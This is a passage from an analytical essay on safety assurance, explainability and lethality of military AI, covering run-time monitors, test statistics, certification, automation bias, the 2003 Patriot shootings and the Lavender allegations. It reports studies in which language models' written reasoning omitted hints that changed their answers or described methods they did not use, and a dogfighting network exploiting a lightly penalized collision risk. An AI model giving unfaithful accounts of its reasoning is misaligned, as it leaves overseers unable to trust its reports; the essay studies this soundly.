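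The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If it relies on the same camera as the main controller, and the camera misses the broken-down vehicle, the monitor has no distance from which to calculate h. Similarly, a monitor on the YFQ-42A that took its centre-of-gravity figure from the faulty autopilot would have predicted a safe flight. Separate sensors help, but they add weight and expense, and their readings of what is in the road may still conflict.

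### The X-62A flights

The best-known test of a learned controller in a full-size military aircraft used the X-62A, an unarmed two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA chose dogfighting, close combat between aircraft, as a hard problem that could help pilots learn how far to trust a machine.

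The controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A network flies a huge number of simulated fights and receives a score for each, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the moves that led to high scores more likely. In a simulated contest that DARPA held in 2020, a network from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly by making head-on gun attacks at ranges that pilot training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The simulation penalized this risk only lightly, so the network learned to take it. Before such a controller could fly near a real pilot, engineers had to build the safety rules into its training and add other protections.

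The X-62A suited this because its designers built it to fly untrusted control software. If the experimental software takes it beyond set limits, the aircraft reverts to its ordinary flight controls. Safety pilots on board can also switch the software off. This is essentially run-time assurance with humans as an extra layer.

According to DARPA, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. All the weapons were simulated. The safety pilots did not need to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won, but it reported that the software followed the training rules.

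Flying a learned controller close to another aircraft without hurting anyone was an achievement, especially since organisations that fly experimental aircraft often need months to approve a change to flight-critical software. But the fights were one against one, within visual range and over a test area, against an opponent who also wanted everyone to land safely. They provide very little evidence of how often the controller would do something dangerous over thousands of hours.

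Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software controlled the aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moved to fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. The Air Force also began converting F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so it could test autonomy software on more than one aircraft.

### What failure-free hours can prove

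Twenty-one flights can establish little about a machine's failure rate. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

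A tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to show that a truck's software fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. One truck running day and night would take 34 years to do this. If the software fails once during the test, the total rises to about 474,000 hours. Civil aviation authorities require catastrophic failures in airliners to be far rarer, about one in a billion flight hours, and no fleet could demonstrate that by testing alone.

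The same rule can be applied to whole flights. Even if the safety pilots had not intervened on any of the X-62A's 21 flights, the record would still be compatible with a failure on about one flight in seven.

A fleet of a hundred trucks, each running ten hours a day, would reach 300,000 hours in 300 days. But the calculation is valid only if failures are independent and happen at a constant rate, testers notice every failure, test conditions match real use, and the machine does not change during testing.

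Software updates violate the last assumption. Strictly, the count of hours restarts at zero with each new version, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. If the hundred trucks receive an update every week, each version collects 7,000 hours, and the best available bound is one failure in about 2,300 hours. Engineers can argue that the evidence about the brakes remains valid after a small change to the radio software, but they then rely on their analysis of the design as well as on the hours. In an extreme case, the X-62A team changed 100,000 lines of code, so its first and last flights tested substantially different programs.

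An adversary can make a system fail far more often than it did in testing. A test's failure rate reflects how often difficult conditions occur by chance, but an enemy looks for those conditions and reproduces them. If an enemy discovers that a particular pattern of tape on a road makes autonomous trucks swerve, the failure rate on roads taped that way may be close to 100%. The failures would not be independent either, because every truck with that software has the same weakness. Stumborg and colleagues ask for tests that represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected environment as far as practicable. That is sensible, but testers cannot sample tricks that nobody has invented yet.

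Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addresses part of the problem by requiring monitoring to identify when changes to a weapon system's design or environment call for more testing. Like the rest of the directive, this requirement does not apply to an unarmed truck.

Run-time assurance can reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate. Suppose the main controller gives a dangerous command no more than once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup miss no more than one dangerous command in 1,000. Showing the first rate takes about 300 failure-free hours. Showing the second takes about 3,000 successful trials, in which testers can stage the dangerous commands. Multiplying the two rates gives no more than one uncontrolled failure in 100,000 hours, with a small fraction of the effort needed to test for that rate directly and only slightly less confidence. Developers can also change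 the main controller every week without invalidating the monitor's trials, although the controller still needs its own 300 hours after each change.

This multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the main controller's mistakes. They aren't independent if heavy dust blinds both at once, or if an enemy finds an input that deceives both. The staged commands must also resemble the main controller's real mistakes, and each new version may make new ones. Even so, I think most engineers would rather defend a few thousand trials of a simple monitor than 300,000 hours of a network that recently changed.

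### Certifying learned components

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a component meets its safety requirements. Developers who follow DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software in civil aviation, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

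A neural network can pass much of this without revealing anything useful. Its code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and a single image may run nearly every line. Its behaviour comes from perhaps millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for people". The code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for its most critical software has the same weakness. The standard dates from 2012 and has no provisions for machine learning, though the Pentagon has since begun revising it. *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announces a separate guide that assesses the state of AI and sets out safety precepts for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems.

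Some neural networks can be mathematically proved to meet a safety requirement. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University examined 45 small networks built for an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would never give particular wrong advice within certain ranges of distance, angle and speed. Later tools can handle larger networks. Such a proof requires stating the requirement in terms of the network's inputs, which is possible when these are a distance and an angle. When the input is a camera image, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a soldier. Hall distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks that it operates as intended. A network that recognises people has no precise requirement to verify it against, so most of the checking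 has to be done by testing.

Developers can narrow the problem by freezing the network before it enters service, so that it stops learning, and by restricting the truck to the roads, weather and speeds that the tests covered. They can also certify the monitor and treat the network as untrusted. This is the most promising approach for hazards that a simple sensor can detect by measuring quantities such as distance, altitude or speed.

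This approach works less well when safety depends on knowing what an object is. A plain radar that holds the brakes for anything solid would protect the mechanic in front of the third truck, and engineers could check it thoroughly. On the road, the same radar would stop the convoy for a cardboard box. If the army wants trucks that drive through boxes but stop for people, it has to rely on the learned component to tell them apart, which is where certification is weakest. Under MIL-STD-882E, somebody may then have to formally accept a High risk.

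## Explainability: what must be explained, to whom, and whether it helps

An official who accepts a High risk from a learned component will want to know why it classifies one shape as a soldier and another as a cardboard box. People also need explanations when nobody is near the machine. Suppose an unarmed reconnaissance drone photographs a vehicle, and its software labels the vehicle "hostile" with a score of 0.83. The drone cannot attack the vehicle, but someone who reads the label might. Explainability is how well a person can account for that label in terms they can use, and different people need very different terms.

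### What the terms mean

The drone's software is transparent to an engineer who can inspect its code, its training images and the numbers inside its neural network. The engineer may still be able to explain very little of what the software does, because none of those numbers represents a concept such as "turret".

Software is interpretable if a person can follow every step it takes from photograph to label. One example is a checklist that returns "hostile" whenever the photograph shows tracks, a turret and a certain hull shape. Many writers use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but the difference is useful. Unlike an interpretable model, an opaque one needs a second tool to explain it, and that tool can be wrong.

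Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, software and human decisions produced an outcome. For the drone, this means logging the photograph, the software version, the score, and the name of the analyst who passed the label on. Even a complete log may not explain the label, because it records that version 4.2 gave a score of 0.83 at 06:14 but not why.

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the software will do. If a crew knows from experience that the software mistakes grain lorries for rocket launchers at dusk, that error is predictable, even if no engineer has found the reason.

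The label "hostile" also combines two judgements, what the vehicle is and whose it is. A photograph is decent evidence of what it is. If both armies drive the same model of tank, evidence of whose it is has to come from markings, location or other reports. An explanation that highlights the turret then supports the judgement that the vehicle is a tank, but not that it is hostile.

### Who needs to know what

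The developer needs to know which parts of the photograph led to the label, in enough detail to fix a mistake. If most of the hostile vehicles in the training images stood in mud, the network may have learned to recognise mud. A developer who discovers this can collect better images.

A tester cares more about when the software fails than about how it works inside. The tester needs error rates for different seasons, camera angles and vehicle types, and needs to know whether a vehicle's score matches the actual chance that it is hostile. If only 60% of vehicles with scores near 0.83 are hostile, people will trust the score too much. An explanation of what the network relies on helps the tester choose what to try next, such as civilian tractors in mud.

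The operator has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to pass on the software's label, discard it or look again. A short warning that the software is unreliable at this angle, or an unprocessed photograph that the operator can check, may be more useful than a picture of the network's inner workings.

The commander, who may never see the photograph, needs to know how far to trust the label. That depends on how often such labels are wrong in this area and what independent evidence supports this one. A second report of a hostile vehicle is not independent if it comes from the same software as the first.

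If the vehicle turns out to have been a farmer's, an accident investigator needs the log, a stored copy of the exact software used at the time, and the ability to run the photograph through it again. Without them, any later explanation is a guess about a program that has probably changed since.

### What the rules ask for

For weapons, the Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires the technology and its data to be open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". Because the wording is "by" rather than "to", an engineer who can explain the software may satisfy the clause even if the machine never gives its operator a reason. For operators, the directive calls for an interface that trained people can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and a clear indication of which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.

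The unarmed drone is outside the directive's scope, so that clause does not apply to it, but the traceability principle does because it covers the department's AI in general. That principle calls for documentation and for staff with "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The drone programme must therefore have competent staff and good records, but it does not have to give users the reason for a particular label. NATO's equivalent principle, which also covers all military uses of AI, is titled "Explainability and Traceability" but calls only for applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

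The directive also orders two Pentagon offices to turn the AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements". That is difficult for explainability because researchers don't agree on how to test it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user experiments, found no unified way of evaluating explanations. A contract can require a drone to detect 95% of tanks in a test set, but nobody has a comparable number for how good its explanations must be.

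### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Pentagon has paid for much of the research on this problem. DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016, and research teams worked on it from 2017 to 2021. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme aimed to produce models that were easier to understand but about as accurate. Users were meant to learn why a system made a particular decision, what its strengths and weaknesses were, and roughly how it would behave in future.

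*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists DARPA's three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, such as "turret" or "wheel".
- Interpretable models replace the network with something whose structure a person can follow.
- Model induction leaves the network alone, watches how its outputs change with its inputs, and fits a simpler model to the pattern.

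LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, shows how model induction works. Applied to the drone, it would divide the photograph into patches and make several hundred copies with different patches greyed out. It would run the classifier on every copy and then fit a simple sum to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the weight w₁ estimates how much that patch adds to the "hostile" score. If the patch with the largest weight shows the mud behind the vehicle, the developer has found a fault.

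Ribeiro's team tested explanations on 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The team trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the students trusted it at first, and only three did after seeing which parts of the image it relied on. The study was small and the fault was planted, but the result is encouraging for people in the developer's position.

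DARPA focused more on end users, with mixed results. David Gunning, who started the programme, and three colleagues reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, most of them without a researcher guiding them. Participants preferred decisions that came with explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make it worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, which is also when a drone operator would need them.

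*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's final experiment, in which participants played a custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. The team had to overcome "impressively wrong mental models" of what the helper could do, and participants who understood it better worked with it better. However, participants had also had more practice by the time they saw the explanations, which could account for some of the improvement. In a game, people can also learn that a helper is unreliable without serious consequences.

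User studies were still unusual when the programme ended. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found 97 relevant papers from the previous five years and judged such evaluations "rather sparse". Most new explanation methods came from people who could already read the models' code and who may have overestimated how much others could learn from a heat map.

### Whether explanations are true

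An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output. If the drone's software highlights the turret, a tester can blur that part of the photograph and run it again. If the score stays at 0.83, the turret cannot have been necessary for the label, even if it looked like a sensible reason. The test is imperfect because a blurred patch is itself unusual and may cause new errors.

Some popular methods have failed even easier tests. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly it affects the score, often using the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers in image networks with random ones. The networks could no longer recognise anything, yet some methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those methods were mostly tracing the outlines of objects in the picture,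 so an operator would have seen a tank outlined whether or not the network could recognise one.

Newer systems can write their reasons in sentences, which are easier to read but no more certain to reflect how the system reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

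Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced computations inside a smaller model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, a correct method taught in school but not the one it had used.

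Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated, but the method still matters for the drone. If its software outputs "hostile because of the reactive armour", a tester should change the armour and see whether the output changes. Until then, the tester should not treat the sentence as evidence about the software.

Whether an explanation is faithful does not settle whether it helps someone decide. Much of the research on usefulness measures users' trust in the AI. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Greater trust helps a military user only if it is deserved. The more useful measure is whether people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, and explanations often fail to improve this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found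 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) looked for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

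Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their first answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

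People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer does not necessarily show bias. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they averaged only 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. The experiment is better evidence that reliance varies with background than that any particular group relies too much.

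Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the original sample who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model were about 8% and 18%.

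The cadets' training may have helped, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds correct against 52% for the comparison group. The difference in bias remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI became far more familiar, or for whatever leads people to choose a military academy.

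Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who was already right and didn't change would then be counted as rejecting good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which suggests that they left out almost none.

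The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. In the earlier public sample, the description of testing mattered mostly to people who already trusted AI. Trained users may therefore make good use of a plain statement about testing, which is much easier to provide than a faithful explanation of a neural network.

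Neither experiment offered participants any explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The participants were also not tired or in danger. Real operators may have to make judgments much faster than they can check them. Critics raised this worry at a Washington hearing, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

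### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a weapon, unlike the drone, but its crews and the drone's operator both had to decide whether to believe a machine's classification of something they could not see.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power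 without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered many such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that an ordinary jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. It also found that crews had learned to react quickly and "trust the Patriot system", with little training in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

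Patriot classified targets using rules that an engineer could have read, so the system was interpretable in principle, but this did not help the crew. An automatic explanation might even have made things worse. "Anti-radiation missile: right speed, descending towards you, no reply to query" would have accurately described the system's reasoning, but it would have sounded like confirmation that the target was a missile. The crew needed to know that a friendly jet whose transponder was not working would produce the same list.

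They also needed to know how rare real missiles were. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives figures from a Pentagon advisory board. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the number of real attacks. This is only an illustration, because many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows how about half of a classifier's missile reports can be false even when it identifies almost every aircraft correctly.

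The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. This is a worse sign for the system than carelessness would have been, because the crew did what it had learned to do.

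The second shooting came less than two weeks later. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders had tried to make the system safer after it shot down the Tornado. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take one more step before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

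An explanation of the classification would have been of limited use to that officer, who needed to know what the machine would do next. Directive 3000.09 addresses this kind of mistake by requiring interfaces that show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, but the requirement applies only to weapons. An analyst could make the same kind of mistake with software that automatically forwards a drone's labels once somebody marks a channel "ready".

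Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in a 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications and to know when to ask the system for confirming evidence, which is a kind of explanation. But similar mistakes still occurred in later tests when events departed from the script, and Hawley thought the training remained too short.

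Hawley regards the shootings as "normal accidents", a sociologist's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems eventually produce. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more blame on the distance between soldiers and the people who write their software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision when run for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long. Ding's account fits the Tornado case well too, since the over-broad criteria were a choice that somebody could have changed before the war. It also means that explanation has to go both ways, because developers need to know how people actually use their software.

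*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that doctrine and training can build automation bias into an organisation, so two services can trust similar technology to quite different degrees. Aegis also provides the best-known example of the opposite error. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the report, Aegis had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A rule that simply told crews to distrust their machines would therefore also lead to deaths.

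### Whether explainability should be mandatory

The case for making explainability a legal or contractual requirement has four steps:

1. People who act on a machine's output must be able to check it when lives depend on it.
2. They cannot check it properly without knowing why the machine produced it.
3. Available methods can give them reasons that are both true and usable.
4. The benefit is worth any loss of performance.

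The law of war obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), the legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers found that the law does not regulate opacity directly, but that a model whose behaviour people can neither foresee nor explain may make such duties so hard to fulfil that using it could be illegal. They were writing about weapons, whereas a drone that labels a possible target does so a step before any weapon is used. The officer who relies on that label still has the same duty to verify the target.

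The claim that operators need a system's reasons to check its output is much weaker. An operator can check the drone's label by looking at the photograph or sending a second aircraft. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to be able to predict when a system will work. He compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn what behaviour to expect without being able to explain it. He thinks explanations mainly serve designers and the people who investigate faults. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

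The Patriot evidence mostly supports Wood, since the crews lacked a sense of when the system would fail. But he assumes that designers act in good faith and set cautious targeting criteria, accepting missed targets to avoid false ones. Patriot's designers made the opposite trade-off for anti-radiation missiles. Test results are also less dependable here than in medicine, because an enemy can repaint its vehicles. An officer who knows that the error rate is 5% still can't tell whether a particular label is wrong. A faithful explanation sometimes makes that possible, if it shows that the software based the label on the mud.

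The weakest part of the case is the assumption that current methods can supply such explanations. These methods have worked for people with technical training and time to think, as in the wolf experiment, but the results for hurried users are poor, and some explanations are untrue. Wood adds that merely having an explanation may persuade people that mistakes are less likely. So if a contractor can meet an explainability requirement by putting a plausible heat map on the screen, the requirement could reduce safety.

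Opaque models may also be more accurate, particularly with images. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretability usually reduces accuracy, and for data in tables, such as maintenance records, simple models often do about as well. For photographs taken from a moving drone, a loss of accuracy is harder to rule out. Suppose an opaque model wrongly labels 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles as hostile, and an interpretable one mislabels 30. If operators catch a fifth of the opaque model's errors, 16 remain. Operators of the interpretable model would have to catch nearly half of its errors to do as well. They might, but an army should measure this before it requires interpretable models.

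Explanations also create a secrecy problem, because someone who knows exactly why the software classifies a vehicle as hostile knows how to disguise one. This is a good reason to restrict who sees the explanations, but developers still need them. A developer who cannot explain the software's classifications will not notice the disguise either.

A narrower requirement is easier to defend. Traceability should be mandatory for any military AI, armed or not, whose output may contribute to a death, since keeping logs and old copies of the software costs little and does not reduce accuracy. Developers and testers should have to show what the model relies on and provide evidence that their explanation method accurately reflects the model. Operators should receive a tested list of the conditions in which the software fails and an independent way to check the software. They should get explanations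 of individual labels only if trials with similar operators show that these explanations improve decisions.

Buyers would have to impose these requirements early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, treats opacity as a design problem rather than an operator's problem. It recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because once a system is fielded, it is largely too late to change how well anyone can oversee it. The report is about weapons, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a drone that no senior official has to review. The contract would also have to cover the software that receives the drone's labels. Otherwise, an artillery officer may see only a red marker on a map, while the photograph, the score and the list of known mistakes stay on someone else's server.

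## Lethality: how a system without a weapon contributes to deaths

An artillery officer who fires at a red marker relies on software that carries no weapon, and its makers could honestly call it non-lethal. The software has no lethality under the classical view, which Watson (2026) describes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*. That view defines lethality as the capacity of a weapon or a force to cause physical harm, and analysts assess it by attributes such as range, accuracy and rate of fire.

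The measure works well for comparing guns but is less useful for finding out why somebody died, because a weapon is used late in the targeting process. US joint targeting follows six steps, which the Modern War Institute lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The weapon is used in the "engage" step, and unarmed systems can do much of the work in the other five.

### Four relations to a death

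A machine can contribute to a death by applying force, which weapons are designed to do. An unarmed machine can also do this by accident, as the runaway GARC drone boat nearly did when it capsized the towboat. System safety, with its hazard ratings and run-time monitors, deals mostly with accidental deaths of this kind.

Software can also identify people or places for others to attack. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, for example. If it marks the wrong person, a bomb may kill that person without malfunctioning.

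Other systems enable an attack by supplying navigation, communications or surveillance, without selecting the target. The Conversation describes an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly monitored people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Although it had no influence on who was marked, it affected where and when an attack took place, and therefore who else was in the building.

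A system can also fail to prevent a death. *ATRACT* (2026) proposes a battlefield triage system that combines drone cameras with sensors worn by soldiers. The system sorts injuries into low, mild and severe, and a person makes the final decision. If it rates a soldier with internal bleeding as mildly injured, and the medic goes to someone else first, the soldier may die of a wound that a surgeon could have treated.

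One system can fall under several of these relations. A surveillance drone might find a target and later find a wounded soldier. Each relation still needs its own test, because a drone could fly a million kilometres without a collision and still have software that picks out the wrong people.

### The reassuring argument

Defenders of unarmed military AI often rely on a short argument:

1. The system does not select and attack targets.
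2. A human decides whether to attack.
3. Therefore the system raises no concern about lethality.

Senior US officials have often stated the premise that humans make the decisions. According to CNN, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his statement. Neither man drew the conclusion, but people who hear such statements can easily draw it themselves.

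The claim that the system does not select and attack targets is usually true, because otherwise it would be an autonomous weapon. But the claim is irrelevant to a truck accident or a triage error, which may involve no attack at all.

Even if a human does decide, the conclusion follows only if that decision cancels whatever the software contributed. Suppose a hospital's software swaps the labels on two scans and a surgeon removes the wrong kidney. The surgeon decided to operate and is accountable for it, but the software's error is still a safety concern.

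One can repair the argument by treating the human as a filter that catches the software's mistakes. Whether the human does catch them is a factual question that depends on whether the reviewer has enough time to look, information from somewhere other than the software, and the authority to say no and have that refusal stand. Several US senators have introduced bills on military AI in 2026. Nearly all of these bills require some form of human control, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that they leave open how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

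A simple formula shows what the filter has to achieve:

wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of recommendations, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The formula assumes that an attack follows every recommendation that passes review. Human review reduces the number of wrong attacks only when reviewers catch wrong recommendations. If they approve everything, c is zero and the number of wrong attacks is the same as it would be without review.

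### Lavender

The best-known allegation that c was close to zero comes from *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described to Abraham a machine-learning system that scored Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets for air strikes.

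According to +972 Magazine, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without checking why it had selected someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The army reportedly gave its approval after staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90% correct.

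If the 10% error rate in the sample holds for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. For a random sample of 400, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The estimate could be further off if the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, because they would have repeated some of its mistakes. These figures are not death counts, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

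Lavender's error rate, like Patriot's, depends heavily on the group over which it is calculated. Gaza had roughly half a million adult men before the war. If about 470,000 of them were not militants and Lavender wrongly marked 3,700, it misclassified fewer than 1% of those non-militants, although one in ten of its marks was wrong.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for a hundred analysts. An army at war might not have had a hundred analysts to spare, and some targets would have moved in the meantime. Still, a 20-second review looks like a choice about staffing and pace rather than a requirement of the technology.

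Checking a target's sex also can't catch most mistakes. Suppose 5% of the people Lavender wrongly marked were women, and the reviewers caught every one. They would have removed 185 of the 3,700 wrong names, reducing the share of wrong names on the list from 10% to about 9.5%. In the formula, c would be 0.05. The officer had authority but very little time, and apparently no information that could show whether a man had the wrong name, an old phone or a civilian job.

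+972 Magazine also reported that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. If Lavender wrongly marked someone as a militant, the resulting attack could therefore kill a whole household. People set that limit, and it would have applied even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

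Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because software that cross-references sources can also produce scores, and officers can ignore an army directive. But the two accounts conflict over whether analysts really examined each target. Six officers describing similar practices are meaningful evidence, but they were anonymous, and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of their own habits. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, repeat the figures but note that the military disputes parts of the reporting. Time-stamped review logs would settle most of the dispute, if the army kept them and let independent reviewers see them.

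### The Maven Smart System

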